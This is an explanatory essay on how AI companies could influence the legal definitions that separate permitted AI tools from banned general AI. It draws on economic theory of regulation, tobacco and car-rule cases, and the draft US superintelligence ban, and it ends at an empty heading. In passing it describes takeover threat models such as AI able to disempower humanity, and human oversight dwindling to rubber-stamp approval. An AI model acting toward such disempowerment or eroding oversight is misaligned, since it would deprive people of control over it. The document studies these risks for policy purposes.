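# How Firms Could Shape the Legal Line Between Permitted AI Tools and Banned General AI

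## What a ban on general AI would have to define

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from data how to do a task instead of following instructions that somebody wrote. Some researchers, campaigners and legislators want governments to keep AI tools legal but ban AI that could do nearly all human intellectual work without supervision. Such a law would have to define what it bans, and companies that sell AI stand to gain or lose a lot of money depending on the definition. A company that influences the wording could keep its own products legal while a rival's design becomes illegal, without improving anything it sells.

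Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded and directs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has described in some detail where the line might run. AGI usually stands for "artificial general intelligence", meaning AI at about the human level. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) objects that there is no single human level, because people differ widely and a machine can be far better than them at arithmetic while it lags at something else. He reads the letters as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he sees the worst danger in systems that have a great deal of all three. General AI, the usual target of a proposed ban, combines high autonomy, broad generality and human-level or higher capability. Tool AI lacks that combination, and people build it to extend what they do under their own control. Aguirre's category of tool AI can include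 a brilliant system that only answers questions, systems that are superhuman in a narrow field, and general systems at about human level, provided that people keep them under control.

Superintelligence goes beyond general AI, and its definitions vary. Aguirre reserves the word for AI that far surpasses humans in every domain and outperforms their collective expertise. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill before the US Congress, covers AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in most fields, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a Hong Kong news report. An AI system could therefore meet the bill's definition well before it met Aguirre's.

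Aguirre would tighten requirements as AI becomes strong in more of the three properties. AI that is strong in none would face no requirements. Strength in one could bring a safety review, and strength in two would bring a review, independent audits and registration with a national authority. A developer who wanted to build AI strong in all three would need the authority's approval first, and could release it only with a documented safety case that guarantees a bound on the risk of major harm. The developer would also face strict liability, which means paying for harm whether or not anyone proves carelessness. Aguirre hopes that companies will then decline to build general AI at all. The outright ban in his plan is on exceeding caps on computing power.

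### Three properties that come in degrees

Autonomy means acting independently, as a driverless taxi largely does. Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if it performs many-step tasks, or takes complex actions that matter in the real world, without significant human oversight. He also counts systems that somebody could easily modify to do so. It is unclear how many steps count as many, and oversight can decrease gradually. One version of a shopping assistant might ask its owner to confirm every purchase, the next only those above $50, and a third only those above $500, with no obvious place to draw the line. Reliability also varies by degree. Aguirre points out that a system needs to get each step right 97 per cent of the time to finish a 20-step task about half the time. At 99 per cent, it would finish about four times in five. A routine software update could make that difference,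 and turn a product that people have to watch into one that they leave alone.

A general AI system can do many kinds of task. A chatbot such as ChatGPT can draft a complaint to a landlord, explain a tax form and suggest a dinner, though nobody trained it for each job separately. Aguirre's criteria for generality are a wide scope, performance on tasks that the developers did not deliberately train, and significant ability to learn new ones. He classes image generators as narrow, although a user can ask one for a picture of almost anything. He expects that if a law limits computing power, developers will build hybrids, using perhaps half of their allowance for broad training and the other half to make the model superhuman in a few subjects. Such a model could be classed as narrow or general, depending on which half of its training is considered.

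Intelligence, in this scheme, is competence at cognitive tasks. Within chess, a phone app has more of it than any grandmaster. Aguirre sets the bar at the level of human experts on the tasks that a system does best and, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks. He reports that on GPQA Diamond, an exam of doctoral-level science questions on which human experts average 70 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 56 per cent, o1 scored 78 and o3 scored 88. If legislators drew the line at the experts' average, it would fall between GPT-4o and o1. If they wanted a clear margin above the average and drew it at, for example, 80 per cent, o1 would be legal too.

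Aguirre acknowledges that his categories are points along continuous spectra. He also warns that developers who push hard on one property tend to raise the other two, so it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He lists MuZero, a game-playing program from Google's DeepMind, as an example of both strong generality and strong intelligence. He lists GPT-4, the model that powered ChatGPT in 2023, as strong in generality alone, so MuZero oddly ranks above it in his table of risk tiers. Somebody has to decide where "high" begins, because the technology does not determine the threshold.

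### The facts a definition can turn on

Legislators who have chosen a cut-off still have to say whether a product falls under the ban based on how the developer made it, what it can do, or how people sell or use it.

Facts about how a developer made a system include its architecture and its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. A limit on compute is a bright-line rule, meaning one that depends on a single measurable fact. Developers know the number before the product goes on sale, and auditors can check it. But compute measures danger only indirectly. Aguirre calls it a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. The number also depends on which training is counted. Developers often make a small, cheap model by training it on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. Aguirre would add the large model's training compute to the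 small model's total. Under a rule that counted only the small model's own training, the same product might pass easily.

A ban would have to define whether it applies to individual components or to whole systems. Aguirre favours systems that combine several components, some of them AI and some ordinary software, in a way that people can monitor. He notes that only the combined system would be both highly general and highly capable. Inspectors might therefore prohibit such a system if they examined it as a whole, but not if they examined one component at a time. The choice would affect how well a company that sells one large model competes with a company that sells an assembly of small ones.

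A definition based on capability comes closer to what worries people. An examiner gives the system tasks and compares its results with those of human experts. The outcome depends heavily on which tasks the examiner chooses and on the software around the model, which can supply memory, tools and repeated attempts. A developer can change that software after the test.

That leaves sale and use, where the law could look at, for example, the purpose a company declares for its product or whether a person approves each step. Lawyers would call this a functional definition because it depends on what a product does or how people use it, case by case. It allows the same model to be legal in one setting and illegal in another, which seems sensible for something as adaptable as a chatbot. But it also relies on facts that the seller controls. Aguirre would exempt a system from strict liability if it is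 "weak", roughly below expert level at the tasks its developer intends it for, and the developer states that intention. A requirement of human approval can be just as easy to satisfy without real oversight. Aguirre describes delegation leading to a point where the person only clicks "yes, go ahead".

Whether AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, would be legal depends on how the law defines banned AI. Aguirre puts its training compute at a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's, and GPT-4's at about 2 × 10^25 operations, which makes AlphaFold's about 2 × 10^20. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the US bill would restrict AI trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process exists. AlphaFold used about 1/50,000 of that amount, so it would be legal. If the law instead banned AI that reaches expert level on its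 best task, AlphaFold would be illegal, since Aguirre lists it among his examples of strong intelligence. If the law looked at use, AlphaFold would be legal, because biologists read its predictions and decide for themselves what to do with them. GPT-4 would be illegal under the compute limit but legal under the expert-level test.

Nobody in this debate wants to ban a protein predictor, and Aguirre's highest-risk tier covers only systems with all three properties. But legislators would have to choose a fact to stand in for each property.

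### How a definition can hurt a competitor

One company might sell a very large model that asks permission before each step, while another sells a smaller model that runs overnight unsupervised. A compute limit set between the two would remove the large model from the market, while a rule that a person must approve each step would remove the smaller one. Neither result depends on which product is better or safer.

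A company can use a legal definition against competitors when their products differ from its own on the property the definition tests and the law has heavy consequences for the products it covers. Strict duties burden every company that must meet them, but the definition determines which companies those are, and under a ban, a covered product cannot be sold at all. Definitional lobbying is the attempt to change which products a law covers, rather than how strict its duties are. A company that does this may be acting in good faith. It can recommend a measure on which its own product does well and give sincere safety reasons, which makes its motive hard for outsiders to judge.

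Companies already define AGI to suit their purposes. OpenAI publicly defines it as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Aguirre cites reports of leaked documents in which the company's contract with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that generates $100 billion in revenue for OpenAI.

Aguirre's own plan leaves an opening for companies to lobby over definitions. Company consortia, working with nonprofits and government agencies, would develop the standards that define "weak", "narrow" and "passive", the words that release a product from strict liability. Companies know the systems, which is a decent reason to involve them. But the members would mostly be firms already selling products when the definitions are written, and a start-up with an unfamiliar design would have no representative. Aguirre expects more direct resistance, remarking that companies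 nearly always oppose any particular regulation. A company that expects to lose that fight has good reason to try to influence the definitions.

Firms often lobby over definitions for reasons that have nothing to do with rivals. In 2026, officials in Springfield, Missouri, drafted a bill that sorts data centers by electrical power: under 5 megawatts, 5 to 25, and more than 25. KSMU's *Springfield City Council postpones vote on bill providing definitions for data centers* (2026) reports that members of the Springfield Tech Council feared the city would regulate them as data centers merely because they work with computers. City staff responded with a substitute bill that puts telecommunication facilities in a separate class. This is a carve-out, a clause that removes a named kind of product or business from a definition that would otherwise cover it, and no competitor appears to have lost by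 it. But the industry's category was in the draft before the city had heard from most of the five other groups it approached, and the council postponed its vote until 14 December partly to let them reply.

### No country has enacted a ban

No country was reported to have enacted a ban on general AI or superintelligence by the end of November 2026. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described bills in the United States and the United Kingdom, and Landes reported after the November elections that the two companion US bills were in committee. In Britain, more than 70 members of Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban proposed by their colleague Alex Sobel. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

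The nearest thing to an enacted ban is an ordinance in Bloomington, Indiana, where the city council voted 7–0 on 4 November 2026 to prohibit the distribution and deployment of superintelligence within city limits. Mayor Kerry Thomson vetoed it on 19 November (Askins 2026, *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns*). The nine-member council could override the veto with six votes, and its first opportunity is on 2 December.

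The argument there was largely about the definition. The ordinance covers technology capable of "vastly outperforming any human" in measures of intelligence and of improving itself autonomously, according to Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026). Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, compared it to an ordinance against drugs that are "too strong" and asked how anyone would know. Dave Rollo, the councilmember who wrote it, said that no such AI exists yet and that the ban was not currently enforceable. When he explained where the threshold lies, he pointed to the share of AI training that AI itself carries out, which concerns how a system is made rather than whether it can outperform humans. He also insisted that the ordinance had nothing to do with what local technology firms or the university were using. Thomson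 still cited the city's research and innovation economy among her reasons for the veto.

No country has a ban on general AI in force, so the evidence that companies would shape the definition in one is indirect. It consists of economic theory about rules that raise competitors' costs, the wording of the draft bans, the limits of the tests behind them, past fights over definitions in securities, medical devices and self-driving cars, and the lobbying on AI laws so far.

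## When a legal definition raises a rival's costs

For more than fifty years, economists have studied how firms gain from regulation that hurts others. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually seek out the regulation that governs them, and that it works mainly for their benefit. He treated the state's powers to forbid, compel, tax and pay as things firms want, and asked which of them an industry would choose.

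A cash subsidy attracts new firms, and the old ones then have to share it with them. Stigler used this to explain why American oil refiners preferred limits on imported oil to direct payments. The limits cost the public $5 billion or more a year, and payments of half that amount would have been worth as much to the refiners. He hypothesized that every industry with enough political power will try to control who enters it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Industries also want the state to act against substitutes. Butter producers, in Stigler's example, would like to suppress margarine. A law that permitted one kind of AI and banned another could both keep out new firms and remove a substitute.

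Stigler's most detailed case concerns trucks, which began to take freight from American railroads in the 1920s. By the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more, because a truck that runs between stations competes with the train. Across 48 states, Stigler found that the limits on four-wheel trucks were higher where farmers owned more trucks, where the railroads' average haul was longer (trucks competed poorly over long distances), and where more of the roads had a good surface. These three factors explained about half of the variation. For six-wheel trucks they explained about a quarter, and the effect of road quality was too weak to distinguish from chance. The limits therefore reflected the interests of farmers as well as railroads and,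 less clearly, those of a public that did not want its roads damaged.

Stigler acknowledged that firms rarely get exactly the rule they want. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, and the smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they used, against 3.8 per cent for the largest. Some critics find his main claim too strong. An essay in ProMarket, an economics publication at the University of Chicago, objects to his statement that industry acquires regulation "as a rule". For AI, it is enough that some firms sometimes obtain rules that help them, and a legal definition is one place to look for such help.

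### Making the rival's product dearer

Stigler mostly wrote about an industry that wants protection from outsiders. The economics of a fight between two firms in the same market comes from *Raising Rivals' Costs*, a 1983 working paper by Salop and Scheffman for the US Federal Trade Commission. They compared two ways a large firm can hurt a smaller competitor. It can sell below cost until the competitor gives up, known as predatory pricing, but it loses money faster than its victim and may never earn it back. Or it can raise the competitor's production costs. The competitor then cuts its output, the market price rises, and the large firm profits immediately, whether or not the competitor ever leaves the market. Salop and Scheffman wrote that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the firm behind it almost nothing.

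The firm can gain even when the rule raises its own costs. Salop and Scheffman describe a dominant firm competing with many small ones. If a rule adds $10 to the small firms' cost of producing one more unit, the market price rises by less than $10, because buyers purchase less. Suppose it rises by $6. The dominant firm gains if the rule adds less than $6 to its own average cost. The price rises more when buyers find it hard to go without the product. Salop and Scheffman cite an industry-wide wage agreement that, according to another economist's analysis, raised large firms' costs but raised their smaller competitors' costs more, because the small firms relied on labour where the large ones relied on machines.

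### A worked example with two firms

Two firms sell the same product at a price of 100 minus their total output. The incumbent, which is already selling when legislators write the definition, has a cost per unit of *c*₁, and its rival has a cost per unit of *c*₂. Each firm chooses the output that maximizes its profit, given the other's output. The incumbent's best output is (100 − *c*₁ − the rival's output) ÷ 2, and the rival's is (100 − *c*₂ − the incumbent's output) ÷ 2. Solving the two equations gives the incumbent an output of (100 − 2*c*₁ + *c*₂) ÷ 3. Its profit per unit, which is the price minus *c*₁, equals the same number, so its total profit is that number squared.

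If both firms have a unit cost of 40, each makes 20 units, the price is 60, and each earns 400 per period. If a legal definition then forces the rival to adopt a design that costs 55 per unit, the incumbent makes 25 units and earns 625, although its own product has not improved. The table gives the results for this and four other cases. Buyers' surplus is the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay.

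| What the law does | Incumbent's unit cost | Rival's unit cost | Price | Incumbent's profit | Rival's profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 40 | 60 | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Forces only the rival to redesign | 40 | 55 | 65 | 625 | 100 | 612.50 |
| Burdens the rival heavily and the incumbent lightly | 45 | 55 | 66.67 | 469 | 136 | 556 |
| Burdens both heavily | 55 | 55 | 70 | 225 | 225 | 450 |
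| Bans the rival | 40 | none | 70 | 900 | 0 | 450 |

The incumbent still gains when its own cost rises to 45. In this market it gains whenever its cost rises by less than half as much as the rival's, so with the rival at 55, its cost must stay below 47.50. Buyers pay 70 whether the law imposes a strict duty on both firms or bans the rival, but the duty cuts the incumbent's profit to 225, while the ban raises it to 900. A firm in this position has reason to resist strict duties in general and to work hard to influence whom they cover.

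A ban on the rival is worth 900 − 400 = 500 per period to the incumbent. If a change of wording makes the ban 10 percentage points more likely, the incumbent's expected gain is 0.10 × 500 = 50 per period, whatever the initial chance of a ban. The incumbent would pay up to that amount per period for the change. It pays for lobbying once, but the wording may last for years. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, a gain of 50 a year forever is worth 500 today, more than the 400 the firm now earns in a year.

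Buyers would lose 350 per period from the ban, and the rival would lose 400. A ten-point rise in the risk of a ban therefore costs buyers 35 and the rival 40, a total of 75 against the incumbent's gain of 50. If everyone who stood to lose paid to fight the wording, they would win. But the rival alone cannot outbid the incumbent, and the buyers are many people who each lose little. Stigler stressed this difference between markets and politics. A traveller chooses between the train and the plane by buying a ticket, but asking every citizen to vote on each such question would be extremely expensive, so voters leave the details to representatives. Few AI users would notice a change to a definition in a long bill.

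The example assumes that money can buy ten points of probability, a change nobody can observe in practice. It also has only two firms. If five identical firms shared the market, each would earn 100, and a ban on one of them would raise the others' profits to 144 each. Ten extra points would then be worth only 4.40 to each survivor, and each would be tempted to let the others do the lobbying. So the motive is strongest where there are few competitors, or where the excluded design threatens one particular firm. The example also assumes that the banned rival cannot return with a legal product. If it could redesign at a unit cost of 55, the incumbent's gain would fall from 500 to 225 per period, and ten points would be worth 22.50.

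### Why safety campaigners and companies can want the same rule

Legislators seldom ban a product because a competitor asks them to. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle explained how rules that benefit competitors pass anyway. When he went to Washington in 1976 to review proposed regulations, he was surprised to hear from industry representatives who feared he would remove costly rules. He compared such rules to the laws that close American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they close legal competitors for a day. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can defend in public, so the bootleggers benefit without having to argue for the laws themselves. According to the Cato Institute's *Revisiting Bootleggers & Baptists*, Yandle concluded that social regulation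 lasts when both kinds of group demand it.

One of his older examples is about a definition. In the thirteenth century, the weavers of London obtained a clause in Magna Carta that required all cloth woven in the realm to have the same dimensions as London's. Buyers could reasonably want a uniform measure, and any measure would have given them one, but the choice of London's meant that weavers everywhere else had to change.

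An AI law could attract a similar coalition without any secret agreement. Campaigners who fear superintelligence want a legal limit and may care less whether it is based on compute, autonomy or something else, but companies care a great deal about that choice. Yandle's theory applies even when a company is sincere, because it depends only on who gains and who supplies the public argument. This makes it hard to refute, since nearly every safety rule raises somebody's profits and an economist who looks for a bootlegger will usually find one.

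Yandle also warned firms that rules protecting them can become traps as technology changes. His example was AT&T, whose telephone monopoly rested on wires. Regulation kept the company out of newer fields that its own inventions had helped create, and those fields came to offer better prospects than its protected telephone business. An AI company that secures a low limit on training compute might similarly regret it two years later.

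### Bright-line rules and functional definitions

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compared bright lines with case-by-case judgement in law generally. A speed limit of 50 is a rule because drivers know in advance what it requires, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. Kaplow argued that rules usually take more work to write, since someone has to settle the right content beforehand. Standards are harder for people to interpret when they decide how to act, and harder for courts to apply. People are also more likely to follow a rule because they can easily find out what it requires. But a rule catches some harmless conduct and misses some harmful conduct.

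In Kaplow's terms, a bright line such as a compute threshold is a rule, and a functional definition is a standard. With a bright line, a company has to win only once, when legislators set the number, but outsiders can see the number and question it. With a functional definition, companies can keep arguing for years, product by product, before an agency or a court. That favors firms with large legal departments and officials who know them. A start-up may lose its investors while it waits for a ruling. In the worked example, a 10-point risk of a ban already cuts the rival's expected profit by a tenth.

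Yandle thought that regulators try to minimise their own costs, including those of mistakes and enforcement, and so prefer simple rules that apply to everybody. This is a respectable reason to choose a bright line, and a company whose product falls on the permitted side can cite it.

### Whether a rival can redesign its way out

A legal definition does little harm to an excluded firm that can change its product cheaply, so a competitor gains little by influencing the wording. A 2009 American tax law contained both kinds of definition, which provides a test of this.

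The law raised the federal tax on small cigars from $1.83 to $50.33 per thousand, the same as for cigarettes. The tax on large cigars was 52.75 per cent of the manufacturer's price, up to a maximum. The tax code separates the two by weight alone, and cigars count as small if they weigh 3 pounds or less per thousand. According to *Tobacco Taxes* (2012), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, a company that sold cigars at $50 per thousand would owe $50.33 per thousand if they were small and $26.38 if they were large. Before the change, the same company would have saved $8.53 per thousand by keeping its cigars under the weight limit. Many small cigars already weighed close to 3 pounds per thousand, and manufacturers could make them heavy enough to count as large by packing the tobacco more tightly, using the same machines. Some then changed the label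 from "small cigars" to "filtered cigars" and kept the same package.

Annual sales of small cigars fell from 5.3 billion in the 2008 fiscal year to 0.8 billion in 2011, while sales of large cigars rose from 4.8 billion to 10.3 billion. GAO estimated that the government lost $360 million to $559 million over two and a half years, compared with what it would have collected if nobody had switched. The estimate allowed for smokers who would have bought less at the higher price. GAO's account of the cause relied partly on interviews with officials, industry and health groups, but such a quick and large shift is hard to explain in any other way. Treasury officials told GAO that they had no power to stop manufacturers from legitimately making a heavier cigar.

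The same law created a tax gap between two kinds of loose tobacco, and here the definitions were functional. Roll-your-own tobacco is tobacco that consumers are likely to buy for making cigarettes because of its appearance, type, packaging or labelling. Pipe tobacco is defined in the same way, but for smoking in pipes. The law taxed roll-your-own tobacco at $24.78 a pound and pipe tobacco at $2.83. Annual sales of pipe tobacco rose from 3.2 million pounds to 30.5 million in three years, without a surge in pipe smoking. A representative of one company told GAO that she knew of no difference between the two products except the tax. Another manufacturer marked its pipe tobacco with letters such as MRD, to suggest Marlboro Red. Only three of the 15 pipe tobacco manufacturers GAO approached agreed to talk, but the sales figures do not depend on what they said.

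Treasury first required the words "pipe tobacco" on the package, but sales kept shifting. It then asked for proposals to distinguish the products by their physical traits, and companies suggested moisture, width of cut and variety of leaf. The companies disagreed, and some pointed out that consumers could grind a wide cut into a narrow one at home. Treasury had issued no final standard by March 2012. Congress had not removed either tax gap by February 2026, according to GAO's record of the status of its recommendations.

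A manufacturer can change a cigar in an afternoon, but a car takes years to design. *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2014) studied Japanese fuel-economy targets, which become easier as a car gets heavier. The targets fall in steps, so a car just above a weight threshold faces a noticeably easier target than one just below it. If manufacturers ignored the steps, the number of cars should change smoothly with weight, but Ito and Sallee found cars crowded at the weights where the target drops. From the size of these crowds, they estimated that the policy had led manufacturers to make about 10 per cent of Japanese vehicles heavier, by 110 kilograms on average. Heavier cars burn more fuel, which works against the purpose of the rule, and are more dangerous to people outside them. A rough calculation from the extra deaths put the cost at about $1 billion a year. The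 peer-reviewed 2018 version also reported that weight had risen in response to the regulation.

Firms do not always respond this way. Ito and Sallee mention research on American livestock farms that shrank to stay under a size limit, but also a study of the Clean Air Act, which exempts small plants. That study found that firms moved to less regulated counties, but it found no evidence that they changed their size to escape the rule.

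### When redesign comes too late or costs too much

The cigar makers and the carmakers had several advantages that a banned AI developer might lack. Crossing the legal line cost them little, and they could keep selling the old product, at a higher tax or under a tougher target, while they prepared the new one. Buyers also do not choose cigars based on whether a thousand of them weigh slightly less than 3 pounds.

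The worked example gives a figure for the first of these. When the incumbent's unit cost is 40, the rival's output is (140 − 2*c*₂) ÷ 3, where *c*₂ is the rival's unit cost. Output falls to zero when *c*₂ is 70, so a redesign that adds 30 or more to the rival's unit cost removes it as completely as a ban. At a unit cost of 60, the rival would earn only 44 per period and the incumbent would earn 711.

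A redesign can also have a large one-off cost, such as training a new model from scratch. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, note that the traditional theory concentrated on costs that grow with output. Suppose instead that the new design costs no more per unit but requires a single payment of 3,000. A rival earning 400 per period needs eight periods to recover the money. If it expects the product to become obsolete in five, it leaves the market, and the incumbent's profit rises from 400 to 900 per period. If the rival pays and stays, prices return to where they were, and the incumbent earns 400 as before. So a fixed cost helps the incumbent only if it is high enough to drive the rival out or keep it away for a while. Two periods without the rival would bring the incumbent an extra 1,000, even if the rival then returned with an equally good product.

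The most serious case is a definition based on the feature customers pay for. A model that works overnight without supervision could comply with a rule that a person must approve each step, but it would then be useless to somebody who bought it to work while they slept. In the example, a loss of value has the same effect as a higher cost. If the legal version is worth 15 less to every buyer, the incumbent earns 625, as it would if the rival's unit cost had risen by 15. If it is worth 30 less, the rival is driven out of the market. A developer near a compute threshold may be less affected, because it could train with slightly less compute and sell nearly the same product.

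A functional definition can close off the remaining ways to avoid a law. The weight line let any cigar escape once it was heavy enough. A law that covered every system with a certain ability, however it was built, would leave developers no alternative design to switch to. That would make the law better at stopping a dangerous technology, but also more valuable to a competitor who could get a carve-out. The tobacco evidence suggests, though, that a functional definition is this strong only if the seller can't control the facts it depends on.

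### Telling a safety line from a strategic one

Any line favours somebody, even one that a disinterested expert draws in good faith. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a blog post about the economist Sam Peltzman's view of Stigler, gives examples. American rules that require companies to prove that new drugs are safe and effective impose costs that large firms can bear more easily than small innovators, and the banking reforms of 2010 led many small banks to close. Peltzman argued that rules may be good for health or safety on balance and still reduce competition. Omitting a secondary measure would not avoid the problem either. Ito and Sallee found that when car manufacturers could not trade surplus savings with each other, weight-based targets were more efficient than a single target for every car, because the single target put very unequal costs on different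 manufacturers.

An incumbent's gain from a legal definition proves little about whether the definition is justified. Salop and Scheffman list three conditions for conduct that excludes competitors: the dominant firm profits, its rivals suffer, and consumers lose. These conditions are useful in competition law, but they don't account for a product's danger, so a fully justified ban on a dangerous product could meet all three.

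In the worked example, the two firms and their buyers are 1,600 better off per period with no law than if the market did not exist, and 1,350 better off if the law bans the rival. The ban therefore costs them 250 per period, so it is worth having if the rival's product does more than 250 of harm to other people per period. Since the rival sold 20 units, that means harm of more than 12.50 per unit. The incumbent's extra 500 does not count against the ban, because it comes from the rival and the buyers.

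If the incumbent's product is just as dangerous, the harm per unit would have to exceed 25 to justify the ban, because the incumbent increases its output from 20 units to 30 and total output falls by only 10. This is why unequal treatment of equal risks is the strongest evidence of a strategic definition. The truck limits in Texas and Louisiana are a clear example. A loaded truck does the same damage to a road whether it serves one railroad station or two, and the only relevant difference was that trucks serving two stations competed with the railroads.

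The test needs care because a proxy always treats some equal risks unequally. A compute threshold that separates two equally dangerous models may just be a crude measure. In the truck case, the law halved the limit exactly where competition began. With AI, an investigator would look for exceptions that follow the boundary between companies' products and that differences in risk don't explain.

A rule's cost to the firm that proposes it is also evidence of the firm's motives. In the example, a rule that raised the incumbent's unit cost from 40 to 50 and the rival's to 55 would cut the incumbent's profit to 336. A desire to hurt the rival cannot explain support for such a rule. The firm may believe in it, or it may be trying to prevent something worse. Support for a rule that costs the firm nothing is much weaker evidence of sincerity, but it does not prove bad faith.

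It also helps to ask what a firm would have to do to comply. If the cheapest way to satisfy a definition makes the product safer, the definition is working as a safety rule should. Packing more tobacco into a cigar did not make smokers healthier, and adding 110 kilograms to a car made it worse for everyone outside it. A badly drawn line does not imply a bad motive, though, and neither study claims that a company designed the rule to hurt a competitor.

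Investigators could compare the definition a company supports with those it rejected. If two definitions would reduce the danger about equally, and a company fights for the one that catches only its rival, safety does not explain the choice. The company may still have an innocent reason, such as cheaper testing, and should be able to state it. Investigators could also check whether the threshold a company recommends moves when its own next product gets close to that threshold. Both comparisons depend on records of what the company asked for at each stage, which are often missing when lobbying takes place in private.

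## What the draft bans say and which products they catch

The main American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced it on 3 September 2026. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

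The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and systems with certain dangerous abilities. It would also pause the development of large models and, after the pause, require their developers to hold a licence. Each part has its own definition, so a product can fall outside one definition and still meet another.

### How the definition of superintelligence changed in September

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar that accompanied the announcement, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if its abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if somebody could easily modify it to reach that level. A system also qualifies if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government.

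Twenty days later, the sponsors used different words in a press release, defining superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity (Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*). The bill's definition has the same two parts but says "most domains or tasks", according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

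The removal of "match" matters most. A system that equalled people at everything and beat them at nothing would have been superintelligence under the summary, but it would be legal under the later wording. "Most" is also narrower than "a broad range", since thirty fields out of a hundred might be a broad range but are not most of them. The press release, Stan and The Standard do not mention systems that somebody could easily modify. The later wording also drops "undermining" the government, which might have covered a program that only spread very effective propaganda.

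OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Under the summary, a company that made this claim would have come close to admitting that it sold a banned product whose destruction the new federal agency was supposed to supervise. Under the later wording, the company could argue that its model matched people without exceeding them. That argument would be awkward for OpenAI because its own definition of AGI requires a system to outperform people.

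There is no evidence that lobbying caused the changes. The sponsors' release does not explain them, and neither Stan nor Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that a company asked for them. The wording already varied on 3 September, when the press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described systems that "surpass human intelligence" while the summary had "match or exceed". The staff may not have settled the point, and the summary, published three weeks before the bill, is weak evidence of what the draft then contained.

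Neither the summary nor the later release states which humans the AI has to exceed. A model might beat the average adult in 85 of 100 fields, professionals in 40, and the best person in the field in 5. It would count as superintelligence if "human" means the average adult, but would be legal if it means a professional. Bloomington's ordinance avoids this ambiguity by saying "any human", a standard that is much harder to meet.

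### The pause and its compute threshold

The pause would apply to "advanced" AI, which Stan reports means systems trained on 10^25 or more operations. It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Until then, according to The Standard, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that its developer had not already released. Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular job.

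Even GPT-4 would count as advanced. But the ban on deployment applies to unreleased systems, so a company that already had a large model on the market could apparently keep selling it. A rival that had finished training a similar model and planned to release it the next month would be barred from releasing it. In the two-firm example, the incumbent's profit more than doubles while the rival is off the market.

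The pause would hurt incumbents too. A company could not improve its large model, and if "modify" has its ordinary meaning, it could not repair a flaw in it either. A competitor with a model trained on 9 × 10^24 operations could update it every day. The longer the pause lasted, the more the advantage would shift from the companies with the largest models to those just below the line. Because the pause has no fixed end, companies that gained from it would have reason to want the department to hire slowly.

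A fixed threshold becomes outdated quickly because developers learn to get the same ability from less computing. The Standard reports that the new department's secretary would adjust the threshold every year. This is sensible, but it also gives companies a yearly opportunity to lobby a single official. If the secretary raised the threshold from 10^25 to 3 × 10^25, a company with a model at 2 × 10^25 could resume work on it, but a company with a model at 4 × 10^25 could not.

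After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department, according to Stan. Companies would have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public release, Roll Call reports. The Civil Aeronautics Board used a similar power to keep out new airlines. A charter system would make it possible for the department to be equally restrictive, though nothing in the accounts of the bill suggests that it would be.

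The wording of the bans matters more because the penalties are severe. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution and a permanent end to business. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. HK01 adds that employees who did not make the decisions could be banned from the industry for ten years. A cautious company will therefore avoid products whose legality is unclear. Vague wording may keep products that legislators never meant to ban off the market, while a company whose product is clearly permitted loses nothing from the vagueness.

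### Precursor characteristics

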